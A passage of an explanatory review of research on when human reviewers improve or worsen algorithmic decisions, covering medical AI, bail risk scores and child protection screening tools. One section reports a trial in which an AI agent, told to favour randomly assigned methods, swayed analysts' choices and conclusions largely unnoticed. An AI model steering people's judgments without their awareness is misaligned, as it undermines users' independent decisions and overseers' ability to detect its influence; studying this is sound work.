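Half of the physicians had to record their own classification before seeing the AI's, to keep them from anchoring on its answer. In the last set, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, this is better evidence that the technique did not help than that it does harm.

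The physicians' confidence suggests a reason for the failure. A first opinion is a weak safeguard if people abandon it when contradicted. In the group that answered first, confidence in those first answers dropped, even though unaided accuracy held steady throughout. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that repeated disagreement with a supposedly 96% accurate system led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

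More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and none of the participants could examine a patient. Real systems rarely fail as completely or as quickly as the one in the study, which could make their failures harder to notice. The researchers collected the data in 2023 and 2024, but they set the error rates by hand, so the result depends little on how good AI was at the time.

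### Experts working with newer AI

An early trial with a language model fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues would predict. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult diagnostic cases. Those who could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

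Specialists can reject correct advice even when it concerns a single, well-defined condition. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested five cardiologists on 200 heart ultrasounds, half of them showing a severely narrowed valve. The AI, a specialised image-reading system, gave every severe case a high probability of being severe. Unaided, the cardiologists got 20.6% of the severe cases wrong, and they improved only slightly with the AI's help. Most of their errors were in patients whose pressure readings understated the severity of the disease, and these errors persisted even when the cardiologists had the AI's correct result. They did report faster and more consistently with the AI.

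The cardiologists may have trusted a familiar measurement more than the machine. That would fit the argument in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that clinicians tend to dismiss correct suggestions that contradict their first impression and accept wrong ones that agree with it.

People who have not yet formed an impression seem far easier to lead. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this assumption in a trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026). In the trial, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, to estimate whether a farm advice programme had worked and to recommend expanding or ending it.

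The analysts faced four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. They did not know that a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

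Both options were defensible, so the 86% measures deference rather than error. An analyst with no strong preference may reasonably accept a sound suggestion. But analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial.

People also have less reason to put effort into checking a system that is usually right, because they rarely find errors. KIberblick reports that in 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The trial did not compare a strong agent with a weak one, so it cannot establish that the agent's quality made the analysts passive.

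The coin flips had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, and the planned analysis could not distinguish it from chance. In a further analysis, however, the sides assigned to the agent correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent that influences enough small choices can apparently influence the conclusion without arguing for it. This may not hold in other settings, because the researchers had told the agent to take sides, the analysts were new to the subject of farming, and nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis.

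The agent also improved the quality of the analyses. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, puts the share of analyses with serious flaws in method or code at 55% without AI and 6% with it. All 50 analysts in the main trial had the agent, so these figures rely on a separate group and are much weaker evidence than the main trial's coin-flip comparison. Still, an organisation that banned the agent to protect its staff's independence might well get analyses that were more independent but had more mistakes.

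### What changes as the algorithm improves?

A better algorithm leaves fewer mistakes to catch, and the arithmetic of overrides gives the point at which a useful reviewer becomes a harmful one. For a decision with two possible answers, let *a* be the algorithm's accuracy, *h* the share of its mistakes that a reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right recommendations that the reviewer spoils. The reviewer changes accuracy by

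*h*(1 − *a*) − *fa*,

which is positive only if *a* is below *h*/(*h* + *f*).

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of an algorithm's mistakes and wrongly changes 5% of its correct recommendations. If the algorithm is 80% accurate, the reviewer corrects 120 decisions in every 1,000 and wrongly changes 40, for a net gain of 80. If it is 99% accurate, the same reviewer corrects six and wrongly changes about 50. This reviewer improves overall accuracy only when the algorithm is less than about 92% accurate.

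Real reviewers may stop helping when the advice is much less accurate than that. In the used-car experiment with GPT-5.1, participants corrected about 39% of the wrong advice and replaced about 28% of the right advice with wrong answers. At those rates, they would have improved accuracy only if the advice was right less than about 58% of the time.

People may override a better system less often. If they accept nearly all of its decisions, the results will be almost the same as the algorithm's alone, so the reviewer does little harm but also adds little accuracy. The reviewer's skill also becomes difficult to measure, because a 99% accurate system makes only about ten mistakes in 1,000 cases. That is too few to distinguish a reviewer who catches half of them from one who catches 70%.

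The remaining mistakes are probably harder to see as well. A simple score often goes wrong because it lacks an obvious fact, which a person with the file can supply. When a model that has read the whole file goes wrong, it is more likely to have weighed the facts badly, in a report that still reads well. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) describes a trial in which AI drafts of heart ultrasound reports were no worse than human ones by the trial's standard. The cardiologists who checked the drafts could not tell which were which. Reviewers in that position cannot pick out the machine's work by its look or style in order to check it more closely.

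As KIberblick points out about the Anthropic trial, reviewers who look only for errors will miss a model's one-sided choice between two defensible methods. Such choices can add up across organisations. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. They warn that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus. An agency that asks a second office to check a decision might then mistake agreement for independent confirmation when both offices relied on the same model.

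## Do judges who overrule risk scores decide better or more equally?

Bail courts provide some of the best evidence about overrides outside the laboratory, because judges there see risk scores and often overrule them. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial and on what conditions, such as paying a deposit or reporting to an officer. Legally, the judge should set the lightest conditions that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe.

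Detention before trial does serious harm to defendants. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who was arrested in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. A judge set bail at $7,500. The man could not pay it, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job. It also makes a conviction more likely, because people in jail are more inclined to plead guilty.

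A pretrial risk score estimates the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing or face a new arrest if released. Kentucky's version, in use from March 2011 to July 2013, added up points from twelve yes-or-no questions. For example, a defendant would get seven points for having another case pending, and two each for past misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and the lack of a verified local address for the past year. The total of 13 counted as moderate risk. One more point, for having no verified means of support, would have made the same person high risk. Judges saw only the category, which was the same for scores of 6 and 13.

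Pretrial risk tools predict better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six such tools. Given one defendant who later got into trouble and one who did not, the tools would rank the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge with useful information that the tools lack should have many mistakes to correct.

### Judges against an algorithm they never saw

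Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) made the best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm, using bail cases from New York City. They trained a machine-learning model on defendants whom judges had released, then simulated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to detain. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, the model could have reduced crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Racial disparities would also have shrunk.

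The judges struggled most with high-risk defendants. They put too much weight on the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next-riskiest defendants. A second model, trained to imitate the judges' decisions, did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their usual standards more consistently.

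Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with a model that no judge had consulted, so their results do not show what happens when a judge sees a recommendation and can reject it. They also had to make assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the kinds of cases in which those mistakes occurred would have improved on the judges' decisions, but whether letting it decide every case would have done so depends on how much weight a policymaker gives to each type of error.

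### Measuring overrides at the same release rate

The most detailed evidence on judges who do see a score comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention for everyone with the highest new-arrest score, about 16% of defendants, and release for the rest, often with regular check-ins.

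Judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations. They detained 12% of the people the tool would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained. Release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain, so the recommendation still influenced judges.

A judge might override the tool simply because they want to release more people, or fewer, than its designers did. That is a difference in values rather than a prediction error. To set it aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The judge's effect on accuracy is then

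*Δ* = *M* − *A*,

where *M* is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest, and *A* is the share who would have done so under the algorithm at the same release rate. A positive *Δ* means that the judge's choices about whom to release were worse than the algorithm's.

The court records contain *M* but not *A*, because some of the people whom the algorithm would release were in jail. This is the selective labels problem. To deal with it, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random within a shift, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants.

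For all defendants with scores below a given cut-off, the researchers calculated the share each judge released and the misconduct rate among those released. They fitted a line through the 62 judges' results and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone below the cut-off. The misconduct rate at that point is the estimate of *A*. They repeated this for a series of cut-offs to cover the range of release rates.

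The tool's own cut-off would release 84.5% of defendants, with an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. A judge who released the same share and had a misconduct rate of 16% would therefore have a *Δ* of 2.2 percentage points. The method relies on extending the line correctly, but the extension was short because many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score.

### How many judges beat the score?

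On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10%, or about six in a court of 62, did better.

They also compared the judges' decisions with releasing defendants at random, which would produce the average misconduct rate of all defendants, estimated at 14.7%, whatever share the court released. About 69% of judges had a higher rate. The 69% estimate is much less certain than the 90%, because its standard error of 14 points gives a plausible range of roughly 42% to 97%.

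The 2.4-point and 69% estimates come from the 2023 working paper. In the 2025 version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang report the same 90%/10% split and again conclude that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

The working paper estimates that if the court had released every defendant, 14.7% would have missed court or faced a new arrest, compared with 15.9% of those it did release. This is strong evidence that judges were detaining the wrong people. But releasing everyone would still have led to more missed court dates and new arrests in total. Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those 83 missed court or faced a new arrest. If all 100 had been released, about 15 would have.

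The main measure counts a missed hearing the same as an assault, so it might make judges look inaccurate if they care most about violence. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Results were similar when the researchers analysed defendants of different races, ages and education levels separately. A more sophisticated machine-learning model would have done better than 95% of the judges, although it improved on the simple tool by only 0.4 percentage points.

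These judges had less chance than many others to add something useful. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which was held by video and lasted under five minutes. They usually asked the defendant no questions, and the prosecutor almost never attended. A judge who hears from a lawyer, an employer or a relative might have better reasons to override the score, or the reasons might only be more vivid.

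### What the better judges attended to

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best ones with confidence, so Angelova and colleagues separated judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm from the rest. The rest probably include some judges who did not beat the algorithm, but their overall misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's. The rate for the judges likely to be worse was 3.5 points higher than the algorithm's. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, so the differences were not just luck.

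Both groups overrode the tool about equally often and at similar scores. They also used the tool's inputs in similar ways, but differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult, or for whom court staff had noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to a victim, even though these facts predicted misconduct.

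To test whether private information helped, the researchers modelled how each group of judges usually decided, using only the facts available to the tool. The stronger judges did better than their model, so their departures from it must have reflected useful information. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as the judges in New York had.

Judges occasionally heard the case of someone accused of committing a serious violent crime, such as homicide or rape, while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, weaker judges' release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while stronger judges' rates barely changed. Most of the additional people detained were ones the tool recommended releasing. Misconduct among those released did not detectably fall, and release rates soon returned to normal, which suggests that the judges were reacting to a memorable case rather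 than learning from it.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones reported giving less weight to race when setting money bail and more to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances. Experience, political party and having a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but with so few judges, this could easily be particular to one court.

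The facts in the reports explain only about one point of the weaker judges' 3.5-point deficit and almost none of the stronger judges' advantage. Some of that advantage may have come from the release conditions the judges set rather than from whom they released. The stronger judges imposed supervision 13 percentage points more often and drug or alcohol conditions 9 points more often, while the weaker ones relied more on money bail. If supervision or treatment prevents missed hearings, a judge who orders it will seem better at predicting who will miss one. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to focus on the most relevant facts, but nobody has yet shown that such training would make weaker judges perform as well as stronger ones.

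### A trial in which the judge did better than the score

The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict these findings. Showing the judge the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate, and replacing the judge with the recommendation would have made decisions worse on the trial's measures. Ben-Michael and colleagues report how often the judge and the recommendation agreed.

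| Judge's decision and recommendation | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Both release on a signature | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge releases on a signature, recommendation is cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge requires cash bail, recommendation is a signature | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both require cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and in about 75% after seeing it. The judge demanded cash in about 25% of cases with or without seeing the recommendation, which called for cash in about 36%.

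That gap in severity probably explains much of the apparent contradiction. The mid-Atlantic study compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people. In Dane County, the recommendations were considerably harsher than the judge's own decisions, and their main error was to call for cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

The effect is clearest for violent crime. New violent offences followed only about 5% of the Dane County cases, so never demanding cash bail would seldom be wrong by this measure, and almost any rule that demanded cash more often than the judge would look worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues found a significantly higher error rate for the recommendation on violent offences. But a separate formula, which takes account of local tolerance for risk, turns the scores into a recommendation, so the county could have made the recommendation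 more lenient without changing the scores. The trial is therefore good evidence against automating that recommendation, but weaker evidence that the judge ranked defendants by risk better than the score did.

The judges and the tools also differed. In Dane County, the same judge decided cases with and without the recommendation, which makes the comparison clean but doesn't show how judges vary. If judges' skill varies as much in Wisconsin as in the mid-Atlantic city, a trial there could easily have involved one of the better or worse judges. The mid-Atlantic tool also had the advantage of local data. The city built it from its own defendants' records and updated it several times, whereas the Public Safety Assessment is a national formula.

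Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a large language model would have classified defendants less accurately than the judge. They reported this by October 2024, so the model was at least two years older than the best models of late 2026. The result doesn't predict how a current model would do, especially one that could read the police report and the defendant's full history.

The Wisconsin trial suggests that giving judges a risk score may make little difference, which matters to a court deciding whether to introduce one. The mid-Atlantic study is more relevant to a court whose judges already have a score and often override it, because it found that most overrides there made decisions less accurate.

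### Do overrides make bail more equal?

Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges in the mid-Atlantic city gave up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. They compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same underlying likelihood of misconduct. Only about a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm would have produced. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller gaps, though they did not eliminate them, so more equal treatment in this court did not require less accurate decisions.

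After hearing a violent case, judges released non-white defendants 10 percentage points less often, while the release rate for white defendants changed by less than one point, which could have been chance. One violent case can therefore lead a judge to treat two defendants differently even when they have the same recommendation.

Racial gaps can widen even when a recommendation favours leniency, as happened in Kentucky. In June 2011, a new law there recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants in the low- and moderate-risk categories, which covered about 90% of cases. Judges had previously released only 32% of those defendants without money bail. Albright (2023) found that the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores grew because judges differed in how closely they followed the new recommendations. The abstract of Albright's 2025 version does not mention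 this result.

A racial gap can arise even when each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose two judges each see 100 moderate-risk defendants and release 30% of them without money bail, regardless of race. The first judge sees 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and the second sees 20 white and 80 Black defendants. After they receive a lenient recommendation for these defendants, the first judge raises the rate to 60% and the second to 40%, still regardless of race. Across the two courtrooms, 56% of white defendants and 44% of Black defendants now avoid money bail, up from 30% of each group, but an audit of each judge separately would not find this gap.

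### Who takes the blame for a release?

The Kentucky law also provides evidence about why judges follow recommendations. Judges already had the risk categories when the law took effect in June 2011, and the state kept calculating them the same way. The law only added advice about how to act on them. If judges used algorithms purely as a source of information, this advice should not have changed their decisions.

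The new advice changed judges' decisions substantially. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which received the advice, with high-risk cases, which did not. Decisions to set no money bail rose by about 50% in the first group. The law also required judges to consider the risk categories, so part of that rise might have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the categories in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants just below the high-risk line.

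As a further check, Albright looked at people facing only misdemeanour charges who had no recorded risk factors. A judge hardly needs a score to see that these people are low risk. Even so, the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced judges' risk of blame. Since only mistaken releases come to light, judges have a personal reason to be harsh. After June 2011, a Kentucky judge who released someone could cite the legislature's advice. The data fit this account but do not measure judges' motives. Some judges may instead have accepted the legislature's authority to set a more lenient standard.

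The same pressure can make judges follow harsh advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct hardly changed. If judges start to agree with an algorithm more often, that is therefore poor evidence that they trust its predictions more, since they may only be protecting themselves from blame.

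Changing a bail decision also does not always get someone out of jail. In an earlier study of the Kentucky law, Megan Stevenson (2018) found only a small rise in the number of people released, and judges gradually moved back towards their old habits.

### When the law allows other aims

Bail is a better setting than sentencing for testing predictions, because the law limits what judges may consider in bail decisions. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied Virginia, which introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 so that courts could divert low-risk offenders from prison. The score led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

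One reason was that judges systematically treated young people leniently, even though the tool gave them high scores because they are more likely to reoffend. Judges may have overridden these scores out of mercy rather than because they predicted poorly, so researchers who infer mistakes from sentencing decisions may overstate how badly judges predict.

When judges departed from the Virginia score, they also tended to be harsher on Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against people outside the judge's own group may be responsible. But differences between cases that the data didn't record could also explain the correlation.

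Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had followed the Virginia tool's advice every time it recommended diverting someone from prison, fewer people would have been imprisoned and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The estimate is tentative because it assumes that people who went to prison would have behaved like released people with the same score. If it is roughly right, judges used their discretion to imprison some people the legislature had wanted to divert, which reduced crime slightly.

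### How much do risk scores change in practice?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the literature as a whole that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies did find that where courts used risk tools, the odds of incarceration were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending 15% lower. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, for instance because courts that adopt a tool may be making other changes at the same time. A separate review of 21 articles found little evidence that the tools worsened racial disparities, but it also found few good studies.

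They also find no sign that judges rely too much on scores. Virginia judges relied on the score less over the years, unlike the physicians who kept accepting a failing system's advice. This suggests that courts have had more trouble with poor overrides than with automation bias. Kentucky is a partial exception to both conclusions, because a law backed the advice there and the advice changed bail decisions substantially, at least for a time.

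Nearly all this evidence comes from a few American courts using simple scores that ignore most of the case file. Angelova and colleagues recommend adding to the algorithm the kinds of information that the better judges in their study used well. Some of it, such as notes about threats or mental illness, was already in the reports the judges received. A current language model can read such notes, which a points system cannot easily do. Giving a language model the full report would probably remove part of the best judges' advantage over the old tool, but courts have not yet tested how much would remain.

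## Do child protection workers improve on the risk score?

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study made worse decisions when they overruled a risk score. Child protection workers seem to use such scores better. When workers in a Colorado county could consult one, the children reported to them went on to have fewer hospital admissions for injuries, even though the workers investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. The longest record comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where researchers have studied the same hotline before it had a score, after it adopted one, and during a period when a software fault made some of the scores wrong.

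### What goes into the Allegheny score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that meets the state's definition of abuse, which includes bodily injury and sexual abuse. Workers can decide whether to investigate the other reports, which mostly concern neglect, truancy or parents' drug use. These made up 79% of all reports in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

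The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives each child in a household a score from 1 to 20 for the chance of being removed from home. It uses records of earlier reports, court cases, jail stays and births, but not race. The screener sees only the highest score in the household, so a report about a baby with no history can show a 17 because a teenage brother spent time in foster care. Most of the research covers the first version, used until November 2018, which scored the chance of removal and the chance of another report separately and displayed the higher score.

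The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Screeners do not normally find out what happens to the families afterwards. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) points out that this gives them little opportunity to learn from their mistakes. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county.

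### When the screen showed the wrong score

During the tool's first 17 months, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the calculation could omit part of a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports over which workers had discretion. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but others were wrong by enough to add or remove the label "mandatory", which the software attached when a child's removal score was 18 or more. A supervisor could cancel even an investigation labelled mandatory.

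Workers investigated 66% of all the cases that the software labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it had labelled by mistake. They were therefore more likely to override the software when it was wrong, even though doing so required a supervisor's approval.

The workers were better at recognising scores that were too low. Among reports shown with scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators, who did not see the score, then opened a case for services for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. The workers had apparently picked out families who needed help.

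Workers rarely noticed scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale, and more than half of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation. The caller's description may have justified some of those investigations. A "mistake" in this study is a difference between the displayed score and the one the tool should have produced, so it does not show whether the child was in danger.

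De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers coped partly because they could still open the original records, which contained the missing history. They had also learned to read those records before the county had a score, so staff who start with the tool might do worse. If the tool had shown the facts behind each score, workers might have discovered the fault itself, but they might also have trusted what it showed and stopped checking the records. Families had no way to catch the errors because, according to the Associated Press, they and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores.

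### How workers halved the racial gap

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule under which the county would investigate every child whose report scored 15 or more and no others. It used the corrected scores and data from August 2016 to May 2018. The table gives percentages of all children in each group whose reports were open to discretion. The white figure in the third row can be calculated from the study's totals.

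| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone would investigate | 71.0% | 50.9% |
| Workers dismissed, algorithm would investigate | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Workers investigated, algorithm would dismiss | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Workers with the tool investigated | 61.8% | 52.8% |

The rule would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, while the workers' decisions produced a gap of nine points. Workers departed from the rule about equally often for both groups, in 35% of cases for Black children and 37% for white children. The gap narrowed because their departures more often spared Black children an investigation and more often added one for white children.

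The county has never let the tool decide alone, so the algorithm-alone figures depend on the rule that Cheng and colleagues chose. They picked a cut-off of 15 because it marked the start of the "high risk" band and led to about as many investigations as the workers ordered. That cut-off also gave the second-largest racial gap of any from 10 to 20, but the workers' gap was smaller than the algorithm's at every cut-off in that range. The workers' gap with the tool was only modestly smaller than the 11.3-point gap before the county introduced it.

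The researchers watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021 to find out why workers disagreed with the score. Many of them thought the score gave too much weight to a family's contact with public agencies. The county's data include parents' visits to a public clinic, for example, but not to a private therapist. Black families in the county have had more contact with public agencies on average, so a worker who discounts it will tend to narrow the racial gap even without considering race.

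In one case the researchers observed, a family with a long history of using public mental health services had a score of 20. The screener wanted to dismiss the report because the child was already in custody, which made a home visit pointless. Another family scored 11, which favored dismissal, but the screener recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and neglected teeth. The screener said one or two of these alone would not have been enough.

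Five screeners said they thought about race, because callers might report a Black family for something they would overlook in a white one. Others said they never looked at it, and one supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". These explanations are plausible but not conclusive, because the interviews took place at least three years after the decisions and the researchers had shown the workers the figures on race before asking about fairness.

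The tool was still better than the workers at predicting its own targets. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if a court removed the child within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a dismissal as correct if neither happened. Workers also considered things this measure leaves out, such as whether a child was safe that day. The selective labels problem makes the tool's accuracy uncertain too, because a child whose report the county dismisses is less likely to enter foster care, regardless of the danger at home.

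### When is a smaller gap fairer?

An investigation can frighten a family and bring unwanted supervision, but it can also bring help or save a child's life, so narrowing the gap can do harm.

Suppose 30 of every 100 reported children in one group are in danger, and 20 of every 100 in another. A county that investigated exactly those children would make no errors, and its investigation rates for the two groups would differ by ten percentage points. If it instead dismissed reports about five of the endangered children in the first group and investigated five safe children in the second, the gap would disappear, but five children would lose protection and five families would be investigated needlessly.

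Cheng and colleagues summarise an early evaluation of the Allegheny tool as showing that it narrowed the racial gap in investigation rates but may have widened the gap in accuracy. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services also reported that accuracy may have fallen slightly on one measure, which Cheng and colleagues identify as accuracy among children whose cases were dismissed.

Rittenhouse and colleagues examined 79,725 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the county adopted the tool, to see whether later decisions were better as well as more equal. The gap in investigation rates between reports involving Black children and those involving only white children fell by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9. Among families with the same score and similar reports, it fell by 3.1 points, from 6.4.

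Errors seem to have become rarer for both white and Black families. The share of reports that workers dismissed, only for a court to remove a child within six months, fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white families and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black families. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell from 22% to 18% of reports about white families and from 25% to 20% of reports about Black families. A general trend probably does not explain the improvement, because unconfirmed investigations became more common over the same years among abuse reports, which the county had to investigate regardless of the score.

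This is better evidence of fairness than the gap alone, but removals and confirmed allegations are also decisions by officials, who may treat groups differently. A comparison over time also cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the county. The overall gap fell sharply in the year the tool was introduced and then partly returned, while the reduction among high-scoring families lasted. Because two of the three researchers built the tool, an independent replication would be valuable.

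The two studies' findings on discretion seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that workers made the outcome more equal by departing from the score, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest improvement where the county had limited workers' discretion. Among families scoring 18 to 20, for whom an investigation is usually the default, the racial gap fell by 6.0 points, or about two-thirds.

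Both findings can be true because they concern different gaps. Before the tool, workers treated Black and white families with the same high score differently, and the default made those decisions more uniform. But Black families had higher scores on average, so applying the score mechanically would have produced a wide racial gap even with identical treatment at each score. Workers limited that gap by overriding the score.

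### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a score can help children. It reports a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Households were randomly divided into two groups, and workers could see scores for only one group. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group.

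Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. They heard the full allegation read aloud and looked up the family's history. For households in one group, they could also check a score from 1 to 20 that, as in Allegheny, predicted removal from home within two years. The score did not use the new allegation. The team then talked until it reached a unanimous decision, with no default answer. Workers recorded having looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

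Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics also developed this tool and supplied the scores and random assignments. Grimon and Mills, who did not build the tool, measured results with statewide hospital records that the developers had not used.

Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the score had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so this result alone is suggestive. A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, which just met the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The share of children in the worst 1% on that measure was also lower, at 0.6% instead of 1.5%, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.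 When a technical problem stopped workers from seeing a score they should have had, children did no better than in the group without scores, which makes it more likely that the score itself was responsible.

The county investigated about 30% of children whether or not workers had the score, so the benefit must have come from choosing different children. When workers could consult the score, the children whose reports they dismissed later had somewhat fewer worrying hospital visits than those dismissed without it. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when workers had the score, compared with 6% when they didn't.

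Yet workers did not choose these children by following the score. High-scoring children were about as likely to be investigated as low-scoring ones, and access to the score hardly changed this. When the score was available, the teams' notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether something in the family had recently changed. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score quickly summarised the family's past, which freed workers to think about how the new allegation fitted into it. Almost all of the improvement was in complicated reports, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. This is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it.

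### Risk is different from benefit

A team can reasonably dismiss a high-scoring report because the score estimates how likely a bad outcome is, while the team has to decide whether a visit would help. Let *R*₀ be a child's risk of serious harm if the county dismisses the report, and *R*₁ the risk if it investigates. The benefit of investigating is

*B* = *R*₀ − *R*₁.

Suppose one child has a 40% risk of harm, but a caseworker already visits every week and another investigation would lower the risk only to 37%. A second child has a 15% risk because a violent relative has just moved in, and an investigation would lower it to 5%. Ranking by risk sends the county's only free investigator to the first child, even though an investigation would prevent ten cases of harm per 100 children like the second and only three per 100 children like the first.

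The scores in Allegheny and Colorado measure something even further from *B*, because they predict whether a court will remove a child rather than whether the child will be harmed. A child can score highly because investigators have repeatedly visited the family. In the Colorado trial, 30% of the children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year, so another investigation might have added little.

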